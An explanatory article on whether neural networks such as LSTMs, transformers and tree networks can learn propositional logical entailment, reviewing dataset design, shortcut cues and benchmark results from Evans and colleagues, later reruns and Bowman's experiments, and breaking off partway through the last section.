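# Whether LSTMs and transformers can learn logical entailment from data

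## What logical entailment is and what learning it would mean

One statement logically entails another when the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. "It is raining and it is cold" entails "it is cold", but "it is raining or it is cold" does not. Logicians have exact procedures for checking entailment, whereas neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, without anyone writing the procedure down. For more than a decade, researchers have trained these networks on large collections of statement pairs, each labelled for whether the entailment holds, and then tested them on new pairs. The networks often score well, but researchers dispute what this shows, because a network can score well either by learning the relation itself or by learning regularities that merely accompany it in the training examples.

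### Situations and countermodels

The statement assumed true is the premise, and the statement tested is the hypothesis. In propositional logic, the simplest formal system, both consist of variables such as p and q, each standing for some sentence that is either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A situation is then nothing more than a choice of true or false for each variable. Two variables allow four situations, and a truth table lists them all. Here is the table for the premise "(p or q) and not p" and the hypothesis q:

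| p | q | p or q | not p | (p or q) and not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | false |

The full premise, "p or q, and not p", is true only where p is false and q is true. The hypothesis q is also true there, so the premise entails it. If the premise is just "p or q", it is true in three situations, including one where p is true and q is false. That situation is a countermodel, meaning that the premise is true in it and the hypothesis is false. One countermodel is enough to refute an entailment, so confirming an entailment requires ruling out countermodels in every situation.

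This does not depend on what p and q stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a contrasting case. "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" guarantees that Peter is Greg's cousin, but only because of what "cousin" means, so many philosophers do not count it as a logical consequence. Propositional entailment depends only on the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) includes a law that reflects this: replacing a variable with any formula throughout the premise and hypothesis preserves entailment. If "r and s" replaces p in the example above, the longer premise still entails q, and no new table is needed.

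Entailment requires more than the truth of both statements, or of an "if ... then" statement joining them. Paris is in France and copper conducts electricity, but neither fact entails the other, because either could hold without the other. The label on a training pair therefore depends on every possible situation, which makes the task harder than working out whether a formula is true in one given situation.

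Most software uses an equivalent definition based on satisfiability. A formula is satisfiable when it is true in at least one situation. A countermodel to "A entails B" is a situation where A is true and B is false, so "A and not B" is true there. A therefore entails B exactly when "A and not B" is unsatisfiable. In the example, "(p or q) and not p and not q" is unsatisfiable because it would need both variables to be false and at least one of them to be true. With the weaker premise, "(p or q) and not q" is true when p is true and q is false, which is the same countermodel as before.

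The course text *Semantic Reasoning Methods* works through an example with three variables. The premises are that if Mary loves Pat, she loves Quincy, and that if it is Monday, she loves Pat or Quincy. The question is whether it follows that if it is Monday, she loves Quincy. Of the eight rows in the truth table, the first premise eliminates the two in which she loves Pat but not Quincy. The second eliminates one more, in which it is Monday and she loves neither. Five rows remain, and she loves Quincy in every one where it is Monday, so the conclusion follows.

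Each added variable doubles the number of rows in the table, so n variables give 2ⁿ rows, or 1,024 for ten variables and 1,048,576 for twenty. Programs called SAT solvers search for a situation that makes a formula true without writing out the table, although some formulas are hard even for them. For *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018), Evans, Saxton and colleagues labelled each pair by running a solver on "A and not B".

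### Rules and forward chaining

Much of the later research uses a narrower language of facts and rules. A definite clause is a rule of the form "if A1 and ... and An then B", with no negation and no "or" in the conclusion; a fact is the special case with no conditions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, chose definite clauses because propositional reasoning in general is so much harder. Take two facts, "the oven is on" and "the dough is ready", and three rules:

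1. If the oven is on and the dough is ready, then the bread is baking.
2. If the bread is baking, then the kitchen smells of bread.
3. If the kitchen smells of bread and the window is open, then the neighbours notice.

Forward chaining applies the rules to the established facts until nothing new follows. The first pass adds "the bread is baking" and the next adds "the kitchen smells of bread". Rule 3 never applies because no fact or rule establishes that the window is open, so the procedure stops. Researchers grade such problems by reasoning depth, the number of rule applications on the longest branch of the shallowest proof. "The oven is on" has depth 0 and "the kitchen smells of bread" has depth 2.

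For definite clauses, forward chaining gives the same verdicts as searching for countermodels. Everything it derives is entailed. Suppose it stops without deriving some statement, here "the neighbours notice". Consider the situation in which exactly the derived statements are true and all others are false. The facts hold in it, and so does every rule, because forward chaining would already have derived the conclusion of any rule whose conditions were all true. The underived statement is false there, so this situation is a countermodel. Forward chaining therefore decides entailment exactly, and it does so with little computation. Every pass but the last adds at least one statement, so the number of passes is at most one more than the number of statements. By comparison, a truth table for the six statements in the bakery example would need 64 rows.

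### Three relations under one name

Experiments described as tests of "entailment" or "reasoning" measure three different things: the classical relation just defined, provability under the closed-world assumption, and what a person would typically infer.

The closed-world assumption is the convention that whatever cannot be proved is false. A travel agent relies on it, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), when a database lists no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk and the agent tells the client that there is none. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, adopted the same convention for their facts and rules in English. Its effect shows up as soon as someone adds the fact "the window is open" to the bakery:

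| Statement tested | Classically entailed, before and after | Closed-world answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen smells of bread | yes, yes | true, true |
| The neighbours notice | no, yes | false, true |
| The neighbours do not notice | no, no | true, false |

In the classical column, adding a premise changes a "no" to "yes", but it can never change a "yes" to "no". Any situation in which the old premises and the new one are all true is also one in which the old premises are true, so whatever they entailed still holds. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The closed-world column lacks it. There, "the neighbours do not notice" counted as true only because nothing proved otherwise, and the open window makes the contrary provable.

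For positive statements and rules without negation, the difference is only in wording, since "true" means entailed and "false" means not entailed. The difference affects the answers when rules use negation as failure, where a condition such as "not a penguin" counts as met whenever nobody can prove the opposite. From "if something is a bird and not a penguin, it flies" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. This no longer follows if we add that Tweety is a penguin. Clark and colleagues observe that removing a sentence from such a rulebase may turn a false statement into a true one. A network that used classical entailment to answer questions about these rulebases would get some of them wrong.

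Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one ordinary sentence entails another. Under the standard definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* credits to Dagan and colleagues, one text entails another if people who read the first would usually conclude that the second is very probably true. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sorts sentence pairs into entailment, contradiction and neutral, which covers all remaining pairs. The annotation guidelines quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) accept inferences that are very probable but not certain, and let annotators use common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is also a citizen of it.

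Korman, Mack and colleagues show by example in *Defining Textual Entailment* that logical entailment and what readers typically infer from a text each include cases that the other excludes. Readers infer "there are Algerians in France" from "there are Algerians in Paris", but they need geography to do so. From "most of the passengers survived" they infer that some died, though the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. In the other direction, a self-contradictory premise is true in no situation, so there can be no countermodel and it entails every statement. Yet no reader would infer from a contradiction about the capital of New York that El Paso is the capital of Texas. A long and difficult theorem also follows from its axioms, but a reader would not typically infer it from them.

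*Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (Bowman, 2013) uses a stricter version of the entailment task, which counts only inferences supported by a literal reading and restricts the language to avoid ambiguity. Without some such restriction, wrong answers may come from misread words and right answers from knowledge of the world, so both are weak evidence of whether a model has learned logic.

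### How the networks read a formula

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the calculation on an example, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct label more probable. A formula must be represented as numbers, so each symbol, such as "p", "and" or a bracket, has its own vector (a list of numbers), which training also adjusts. LSTMs and transformers differ in how they combine these vectors.

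An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it computes a new fixed-size memory from the old one and the next symbol's vector. After the last symbol, this memory is its only record of the formula. In "(p or q) and not p", for example, when the network reaches the final p, its memory has to reflect that "or" joined p and q inside a bracket, that the bracket has closed, and that "not" applies to whatever comes next. The design does not treat brackets or connectives specially, so the network has to learn their roles in training.

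A tree network receives a formula's parse along with its symbols. It combines the symbols' vectors in the order given by the parse, using a separate learned function for each connective. For "(p or q) and not p", it applies the "or" function to the vectors of p and q, applies the "not" function to the vector of p, and combines the two results with the "and" function. Logical formulas are simple to parse perfectly, but a tree network that is given the parse still solves an easier problem than an LSTM that reads the same formula as a string.

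A transformer processes all positions at once. In each layer, every position receives a weighted mixture of the other positions' vectors, using weights the model computes for each pair of positions. This operation is called attention. Attention alone ignores the order of the symbols, so additional signals mark it. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer formula has more positions but gets no more rounds of processing. An LSTM takes more steps on a longer formula, but it has to pass everything through a memory of the same size.

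Models also differ in whether they process the premise A and hypothesis B separately or together. In what Evans and colleagues call the encoding scheme, a network f turns each formula into a vector separately, and a second, smaller network g predicts from the two vectors whether A entails B, computing g(f(A), f(B)). In their relational scheme, one network takes both formulas as input and computes f(A, B). An LSTM reads them as a single string with a separating symbol between them.

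To answer every pair correctly, a network that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately must give a different vector to each class of equivalent formulas. If formulas A and C are not equivalent, at least one does not entail the other; say A does not entail C. Then the hypothesis C follows from C but not from A, so a network that gave both premises the same vector would get one of those two pairs wrong. With n variables there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such classes: 16 for two variables and about 4.3 billion for five. Reading the formulas together helps an LSTM less than one might expect, because by the time it reaches the separating symbol, it holds the premise only in its fixed-size memory. A transformer avoids this particular bottleneck because positions in the hypothesis can draw directly on each symbol of the premise.

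Many transformers in this research are pretrained. Developers first train a BERT-style model to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, and only afterwards train it on the logic problems. The model is therefore familiar with English grammar and vocabulary before it is trained on any labelled examples. Clark and colleagues measured how much that matters for RoBERTa, a model of this type. They systematically replaced every word in one of their datasets with a random word, which kept the logical structure but destroyed the grammar, and trained the model again. Accuracy was 83.3%, against 99.3% with the original English, so a good part of the performance depends on the problems looking like language. The comparison doesn't show whether pretraining contributes something like inference or just makes the sentences easier to parse.

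### What would count as having learned it

A network that has learned entailment gives right answers whatever names the variables have, however long the formulas are, and whatever procedure produced the problems. All three requirements follow from the definition of entailment. "p and q" entails q for the same reason that "a and b" entails b, so Evans and colleagues hold that a model should ideally treat the two as identical. A network that stores a separate vector for each letter does not do this automatically. The definition also applies to formulas with any number of connectives. It does not depend on where a problem came from, which is why Zhang and colleagues expect a model that has learned to reason to solve examples from any sampling method.

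A reasonable requirement about length is that the network answer correctly throughout a range of lengths it has the capacity to handle. No network of fixed size can be right about formulas of every length, and people lose track of long ones too. Zhang and colleagues capped the size and depth of their problems and showed that suitable parameters exist for solving all of them, so a failure could not be due to lack of capacity.

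Most published accuracies come from in-distribution tests, which use new examples made by the same procedure as the training examples. If no test example duplicates a training example, a model can't pass by memorisation alone, but it can still pass by using a shortcut. For example, if every hypothesis is a single variable and nine in ten premises are plain conjunctions such as "p and q and r", the rule "answer yes if the hypothesis occurs in the premise" is right about all the conjunctions and scores at least 90% on a large test. Making the test even larger would not expose the shortcut, because the mixture of premises would stay the same. On premises like "p or q or r", the rule is wrong every time the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

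Careful design can remove a shortcut as crude as this one, but others are inherent in logical entailment. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements, and the number of rules alone helps predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of cue a statistical feature. They trained a BERT model that was nearly perfect on new problems sampled the same way as its training data, but did far worse on problems sampled differently from the same space, even though the rules of logic were the same.

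That second measurement is an out-of-distribution test, which keeps the task the same but uses examples that come from another procedure or are longer, deeper or built from new symbols. It is the more informative of the two, but failures on it need careful interpretation. If a variable never appeared in training, its vector still has its random initial values, and a wrong answer may be due to those values rather than a failure to learn entailment.

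Yes-or-no labels also make learning harder to judge, because random guessing gets half of them right when they are balanced. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object that scoring only final answers inflates performance, because models sometimes reach the right answer through spurious inferences. They ask instead for proofs that a program can check. Most experiments on LSTMs and transformers apply a less strict standard. Clark and colleagues claim only that their transformer reliably reproduces a formal reasoner's input-output behavior, and leave open whether it is "reasoning". Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model has not learned to reason. Both groups judge a network by its answers, but they differ on how widely the problems must vary before correct answers show that it has learned entailment.

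## Pairs of logical formulas: the 2018 experiment of Evans and colleagues

Evans and colleagues at DeepMind trained eleven models on 100,000 labelled pairs of propositional formulas to predict whether the first formula entails the second. On new pairs, an LSTM was right 68.3% of the time. A transformer was right 56.8% of the time, no better than a model that ignores the order of the symbols. A network the group designed scored 98.6%, but much of that accuracy comes from what they built into it. They tried only a narrow range of transformers, which may explain much of the transformer's low score.

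### Making the pairs

The simplest way to build such a dataset is to sample formulas at random and keep equal numbers of true and false entailments. Evans and colleagues made a trial set of 50,000 pairs this way and found that properties of the individual formulas correlated with the labels. A premise that entails something tends to be specific, and the premises of true entailments held in 3.7 situations on average, compared with 10.3 for false ones. The main connective was "and" in 35% of the premises of true entailments but only 20% of the others, and the hypotheses showed the opposite pattern. A network could therefore beat chance using only the main connectives.

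Their remedy was to collect formulas in sets of four, two premises and two hypotheses, where each premise entails exactly one of the hypotheses. The paper gives this example:

| Premise | entails "p or q"? | entails "not q"? |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | no |
| not p and not q | no | yes |

Each formula occurs in one true and one false entailment, so neither the premise alone nor the hypothesis alone can predict the label. The design also limits models that score each formula separately and add the two scores. The two true pairs in a set contain the same four formulas as the two false pairs, so the summed scores have the same average in both groups.

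To find these sets, the group first gathered true entailments, which they confirmed with the SAT solver minisat. They then searched the collection for two pairs that stop being entailments when their hypotheses are swapped. Since each premise and hypothesis must also form a false entailment after the swap, no premise is a contradiction and no hypothesis is true in every situation. The pairs therefore include no examples of the rule that a contradiction entails everything.

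One crude cue remained in the data, the number of variables in the hypothesis that were missing from the premise. It averaged 1.60 in false entailments and 1.25 in true ones. The premise doesn't constrain a variable it doesn't mention, which makes a countermodel more likely. Grouping formulas in fours can't remove this cue, because it depends on the premise and hypothesis together.

Evans and colleagues also wanted to stop networks from succeeding by memorizing the training pairs. They converted every pair to a standard form that ignores variable names, and discarded validation and test items whose form matched a training item. For example, a network trained on the premise p with the hypothesis "not q and p" would not be tested on r with "not s and r".

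### Five test sets

The easy test set comes from the same generator as the training data. The others are out-of-distribution tests of different kinds, with averages as follows:

| Set | Pairs | Variables | Connectives | Rows in the truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100,000 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 52 |
| Easy | 5,000 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 81 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 5.8 | 17.4 | 184 |
| Big | 5,000 | 8.0 | 20.9 | 3,311 |
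| Massive | 2,230 | 18.4 | 49.4 | 848,570 |
| Exam | 100 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |

Easy pairs are slightly larger than training pairs even though the same generator produced both, probably because short formulas are the most likely to match a training item and be removed. The hard set differs from the training set mainly in having more connectives. The group set the generator to produce 15 to 20 per formula, while the training formulas had 1 to 10. The big set has more variables as well as more connectives.

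Evans and colleagues built the massive and exam sets differently. For the massive set, they sampled true entailments with 20 to 26 variables and then altered each hypothesis until it no longer followed. They did the same with 100 classic entailments from logic textbooks to make the exam set. The altered hypotheses appear only in false pairs, so these sets lack the protection against cues in the hypothesis that the sets of four gave. Still, counting symbols doesn't seem to help, at least on the massive set, where both bag-of-words models scored 50%.

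### The scores

Half of the pairs in each set are true entailments, so guessing gets 50%. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Model | Receives the parse | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, linear | no | 51.4 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Bag of words, hidden layer | no | 57.1 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 56.0 |
| Transformer | no | 56.8 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
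| Convolutional encoders | no | 59.7 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| LSTM, both formulas as one string | no | 61.8 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 61.0 |
| Two-way LSTM, one string | no | 64.0 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 50.5 | 66.0 |
| LSTM encoders | no | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Two-way LSTM encoders | no | 65.8 | 58.2 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 78.0 |
| TreeNet encoders | yes | 72.2 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 85.0 |
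| TreeLSTM encoders | yes | 77.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 75.0 |
| PossibleWorldNet | yes | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |

A bag-of-words model averages the vectors of a formula's symbols, so it represents "p and not q" and "q and not p" identically. The linear version only adds up contributions from the two formulas and scores close to chance. The version with a hidden layer can relate one formula's symbols to the other's, which may be how it detects the surplus of new variables. Its score of 57.1% is a useful baseline because a score around that level is no evidence that a model uses a formula's structure.

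The transformer scored at that floor on the easy set and 50.8% on the hard one. With 5,000 pairs, guessing would score within about 1.4 points of 50% in 95% of cases, so the hard-set result is indistinguishable from guessing. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of neighbouring symbols, did only a little better.

LSTM encoders, which read the premise and hypothesis separately, scored clearly above the floor. An LSTM that read both formulas as one string did worse. The LSTMs lost most of their lead over the floor on longer formulas. The plain encoder fell from 68.3% on the easy set to 58.1% on the hard set, while the two tree networks fell by less than four points. TreeLSTM, a tree network with LSTM-style memory, scored 74.2% on both the hard and the big set. Evans and colleagues conclude from this that networks that use the given structure outperform those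 that must work it out from the sequence. The exam set has too few problems to rank models only a few points apart.

The paper's text and table give different scores for the best model, PossibleWorldNet. The table gives 98.6% on the easy set and 96.7% on the hard set, while the text gives 99.3% and 97.3%. Evans and colleagues left both pairs of figures in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The scores for bag of words also differ, at 8.2 points above chance on the easy set in the text and 7.1 in the table. Nothing important depends on which figures are right, and later papers use the table's.

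### How PossibleWorldNet works

PossibleWorldNet is a tree network that evaluates both formulas many times over, each time in a different imagined situation, or "world". It proceeds like this:

1. It draws n vectors of random numbers, w₁ to wₙ. These are the worlds.
2. Each variable has its own learned matrix. Multiplying a world's vector by p's matrix gives a vector that stands for p in that world.
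3. It combines these vectors up the parse, as any tree network does. This gives one vector for the whole premise and one for the whole hypothesis in that world, written s(w, A) and s(w, B).
4. A small learned function f compares the two vectors and returns a number between 0 and 1.
5. The network multiplies the results from all the worlds.

As a formula:

P(A entails B) = f(s(w₁, A), s(w₁, B)) × f(s(w₂, A), s(w₂, B)) × … × f(s(wₙ, A), s(wₙ, B))

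Suppose that training has made the vectors behave like truth values. Then f should be near 0 in a world where the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, and near 1 in every other world. If the premise is "p or q" and the hypothesis is q, a single world where p is true and q is false brings the product close to 0, just as one countermodel refutes an entailment. A "yes" requires f to be close to 1 in every world; for the product of 256 factors to reach 0.9, the factors have to average about 0.9996.

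Adding worlds adds no parameters, because the model applies the same learned functions to every world. Evans and colleagues found that validation errors fell steadily as they raised the number of worlds to a maximum of 256.

They compared this with a much simpler method, which picks random rows of the truth table and answers "no" if any of them is a countermodel. On the hard set, they reported a 75.9% chance of finding a countermodel with 32 rows, 86.5% with 64, 93.4% with 128 and 97.2% with 256. Random draws can repeat, so 32 draws from a 32-row table would miss the only countermodel about 36% of the time.

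This sampler never errs on a true entailment, because there is no countermodel to find. If it detects 97.2% of the false ones, its accuracy on a balanced test is 98.6%, compared with the network's 96.7%. The paper also describes the percentages as estimates of accuracy, in which case the two methods are nearly equal. On either interpretation, PossibleWorldNet does no better than random sampling, though the sampler is given the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and the network has to learn them. For the hard set, 256 worlds is also more than the average number of rows in a truth table, which is 184.

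On the massive set, 256 worlds cover 0.03% of the average truth table, and accuracy drops to 73.4%. Chvalovský (2019), in *Top-Down Neural Model for Formulae*, remarks that testing random truth values achieves similar accuracy. All this fits the suggestion by Evans and colleagues that the network learned to treat random noise as truth values for the variables. However, they inferred this from the scores and did not examine the network's internals.

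Much of the definition of entailment is built into the network's architecture before training. The network evaluates both formulas in the same situations, compares them situation by situation, and lets a single failure outweigh any number of successes. It also receives the parse. It learns from the labels how each connective works, how to turn random numbers into something like truth values, and which combination of values counts as a failure. Evans and colleagues correctly point out that nothing in the design is specific to propositional logic, but the requirement "true in every possible situation" is specific to entailment. TreeNet, which also receives the parse but does not evaluate formulas across situations, scored 72.2% on the easy set, compared with 98.6% for this network. Most of the difference is presumably because this network does not have to discover that entailment is about all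 situations.

### Renaming variables

To teach the networks that variable names don't matter, Evans and colleagues tried renaming the variables in each training pair by applying the same random reordering of the alphabet to both formulas. The label stays correct, and a network gains nothing from associating a particular letter with "yes" or "no". They compare this to flipping and cropping pictures when training an image classifier.

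Tree-based models gained 7 to 15 points from renaming, while convolutional networks and several of the LSTM variants gained only 2 or 3. A tree network already has the formula's structure, so one of the main things left for it to learn may be that the letters are arbitrary. A network still struggling with brackets has more important things to learn. That would explain the difference in gains, but the group didn't test it.

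Renaming variables encourages a network to ignore their names but does not guarantee it. The network still has 26 separate vectors and none for a 27th variable. Later transformer designs are meant to build this guarantee into the network. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) does this through the vectors that represent the symbols. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) compares a transformer that treats symbols as interchangeable with a renaming baseline. *To See the Unseen* (2026) varies the vocabulary from 150 to 9,600 symbols and adds an attention block for copying.

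### Later runs on the same data

DeepMind released the pairs and the program that generates them as *Entailments for Propositional Logic*, and other groups soon got much higher scores on the pairs.

The rerun most relevant to LSTMs is in *Learning Distributed Representations of Symbolic Structure Using Binding and Unbinding Operations* (Tang, Smolensky and de Sa, 2018). The paper proposes a new recurrent unit and compares it with LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. With a memory of 64 numbers, an LSTM that encoded the two formulas separately scored 71.8% on the easy set, close to the original result. Adding attention between the formulas raised the score to 88.7%.

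At the formula lengths seen in training, the LSTM with attention scored eleven points higher than TreeLSTM, even though it never sees a parse. On the hard set, which has longer formulas, the two were nearly equal, at 74.5% and 74.2%. A plain GRU with a memory of 128 numbers dropped even more steeply, from 80.3% on the easy set to 65.9% on the hard one. Structure-aware networks therefore don't always do better. A sequence model can do without the parse at the lengths seen in training, and the parse mainly helps keep accuracy steady as formulas grow.

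In a revised version of the paper, Tang and colleagues used two layers and random renaming for the plain LSTM. They represented each formula by the highest value that each memory component reached anywhere in the sequence, instead of by the final memory alone. They also gave the classifier the differences and products of the two formulas' vectors. Validation accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 68.3% for the LSTM encoders of Evans and colleagues. Both groups used 100,000 training pairs and small memories, so the gain of about twenty points came from choices about training and readout, which have little to do with whether an LSTM can learn entailment.

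Two other reruns used networks that receive the parse of a formula but not its variable names. Chvalovský's network reverses the usual direction of a tree network. It starts with a vector at the top of the formula "if A then B" and passes it down through the connectives to the variables. A recurrent network then combines the vectors that arrive at all occurrences of the same variable, and another combines the results across variables. This resembles how people sometimes check whether a formula is always true, by supposing it false and following the consequences. For example, "(if p then q) or (if q then p)" is false only if both halves are false. The first half is false only if p is true and q is false, and the second only if q is true and p is false. These conditions contradict each other, so the formula can't be false.

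Rawson and Reger (2020), in *Directed Graph Networks for Logical Reasoning*, represented "A and not B" as a graph in which repeated subformulas share a node and all variables carry the same label. Their network passes information along the connections in both directions through 48 layers. A version that ignored the direction of the connections did little better than chance. Adding layers improved the results, especially on the larger problems, as one would expect if distant parts of a formula have to exchange information.

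| Model | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoders, Evans and colleagues | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| LSTM with attention, Tang and colleagues | 88.7 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| PossibleWorldNet, Evans and colleagues | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |
| Top-down network, Chvalovský | 95.3 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 96.0 |
| Graph network, Rawson and Reger | 99.3 | 91.2 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 97.0 |

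Neither of these networks has anything like a list of worlds, so high accuracy on this dataset doesn't require building the definition of entailment into the network. PossibleWorldNet still leads on the hard and big sets, where 256 worlds cover a sizable fraction of the truth table, but it falls well behind on the massive set.

The average truth table in the massive set has about 256 times as many rows as in the big set, yet the top-down network does equally well on both and the graph network does slightly better on the massive one. Either the number of rows is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for these networks, or altering hypotheses produces false pairs that are easier to spot. Chvalovský considers whether the top-down network exploits the dataset in some unforeseen way, but doubts that this is the whole explanation. The same design, trained to recognise equivalent formulas in two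 other collections, scored 98.3% and 80.5% on classes of formulas absent from training.

### What the transformer's score can show

The transformers that Evans and colleagues tried, trained on 100,000 pairs with the settings they searched, learned no more than a bag-of-words model did. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture does not capture hierarchical structure precisely enough for logic, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports.

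The search over transformer settings was reasonable for its time, covering 6, 8 or 10 layers, three dropout rates (the share of connections that training randomly switches off), three learning rates and three random starts, with and without renaming. But the models were narrow. If the general cap of 64 numbers per symbol applied to the transformer too, the largest had roughly 1.5 million parameters. The group also doesn't describe using warm-up (starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually), which often determines whether a deep transformer trains at all. The results table doesn't list training accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the transformer memorised the training pairs without generalising or never fitted them. Only the first kind of failure would be good evidence about what transformers learn from examples of entailment.

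The LSTM reruns add to the doubt about the transformer's score. If better choices could raise an LSTM's score by twenty points on the same data, the transformer's score may be just as far below what it could have reached. When Tang and colleagues added attention, the transformer's central operation, to their LSTM, its score rose from 71.8% to 88.7%.

None of the three reruns included a transformer. The closest evidence comes from a neighbouring task, in which the network reads a satisfiable formula and must write truth values that make it true. In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2020), a transformer gave a wrong assignment only 3.5% of the time. Giving it each symbol's position in the parse tree made no difference at the formula sizes used in training, but without this information its accuracy on larger formulas was only 75.7%. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional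 Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on a corrected version of the data. Their transformers, with about 1.8 million parameters, were hardly bigger than the largest that Evans and colleagues could have trained, but they had 800,000 training formulas and a warm-up of 4,000 steps. All the architectures in the study, including transformers and LSTMs, got at least 87% on new formulas of the same kind.

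Small transformers can evidently learn to handle nested connectives. Finding a satisfying assignment is still easier than judging entailment in one respect, because the model needs only one assignment that works and doesn't have to rule out all the others. These formulas were also relatively easy, since they had at most five variables and, on average, half of all complete assignments satisfied them. Langedijk and colleagues tried adding unsatisfiable formulas, with a special symbol for "no solution", and report that performance hardly changed. This addition makes the task much closer to judging entailment, but the check was preliminary and they give no figures for it.

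More training data is the most likely remedy, though a longer warm-up or a wider network might also have helped, and the published results don't show which would have worked. Other work from the period also suggests that more data would have helped. Tran and colleagues found that transformers matched LSTMs on a different logical language once training covered all formula lengths. Two years later, Clark and colleagues successfully trained a transformer on rules in English, though it had the further advantage of pretraining.

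## Longer formulas and new words in small artificial languages

Other groups have worked with a smaller logical language, with six variables and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". Both LSTMs and transformers can learn entailment in this language when the test formulas are about as long as the training ones, although Evans and colleagues' transformer did no better than a bag of words on their own formulas. Most of the research therefore tests networks on formulas longer than any in the training data.

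### Seven relations between two statements

In these experiments, models classify which of seven relations holds between A and B, rather than whether A entails B. The relations come from a system that MacCartney and Manning published in 2009 for reasoning directly with English words and phrases. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and each relation rules out some of these. The example word pairs in the table come from *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014).

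| Relation | What never happens | Formulas A and B | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A true and B false | p / p or q | turtle / reptile |
| Reverse entailment | A false and B true | p or q / p | reptile / turtle |
| Equivalence | A and B differ | not (not p and not q) / p or q | couch / sofa |
| Negation | A and B agree | p / not p | able / unable |
| Alternation | both true | p and q / not p | turtle / warthog |
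| Cover | both false | p or q / not p | animal / non-turtle |
| Independence | nothing ruled out | p / q | turtle / pet |

The label "entailment" is strict here and excludes equivalence. In the ordinary sense, A entails B when the label is either entailment or equivalence, so the correct label is enough to determine whether A entails B. The seven relations cover every case as long as neither statement is always true or always false. Bowman and his co-authors discarded both kinds of formula, so their data, like that of Evans and colleagues, includes no test of whether a contradiction entails everything.

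### Tree networks on formulas of up to twelve connectives

Bowman and colleagues generated random pairs of formulas with up to 12 connectives each and determined the logical relation between them by checking every assignment of truth values. Random formulas often share few variables and are then almost always independent, so the group limited each pair to at most four of the six variables. They trained on 60,000 pairs with no more than four connectives per formula and tested on 21,000 pairs of all sizes up to 12 connectives per formula.

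Their tree networks give the connectives vectors of their own, just like the variables. A single learned function merges two neighbouring vectors at a time, following the brackets: "p and q" becomes "(p (and q))", so the network first merges "and" with q and then merges the result with p. In the plain version, the function is

y = tanh(M[l; r] + b)

where l and r are the two vectors placed end to end, and training sets the matrix M and the vector b. A stronger version, the tensor network, adds a term that multiplies components of l by components of r. Both versions encode the two formulas separately.

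On new formulas of the sizes seen in training, the plain network scored above 98% and the tensor network above 99%. A bag-of-words model reached only 66.6% even on its training data. Memorising formulas would not have been enough for the two networks' scores on new pairs, because with four variables per pair a formula can have up to about 980,000 distinct meanings, and the training pairs contain at most 120,000 formulas.

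Both tree networks lost accuracy gradually on formulas with more than four connectives. The tensor network was more accurate on short formulas but declined faster. Its merging function has about eight times as many parameters, and Bowman and his co-authors suspect that it learned many specific tree shapes directly, so it had less need for a general way to combine parts. Still, on the longest formulas it was right more than half the time for every relation except equivalence, which occurred only once among them.

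Training on slightly longer formulas nearly removes the decline. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019) report in *Ordered Memory* that a plain tree network trained on formulas with up to six connectives scored 98% on formulas with seven and 96% on formulas with twelve.

### An LSTM that reads the brackets as symbols

These tree networks were given the parse of each formula, which shows which parts belong together. *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures* (Bowman, Manning and Potts, 2015) replaced them with an LSTM that reads the formula from left to right, including the brackets. The brackets contain all the information in the parse, but the LSTM has to learn how to use them.

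The group trained each network three times, on formulas with up to three connectives (62,000 pairs), four (90,000) and six (160,000). When trained on formulas with up to six, three kinds of tree network got between 98.4% and 98.9% of the training data right, and the LSTM got 94.8%. On new pairs with four connectives, the LSTM again scored 94.8%, while the tree networks all exceeded 97%. If the LSTM had memorised its training pairs, it would have scored much higher on them than on new ones, so its weakness was in fitting the task.

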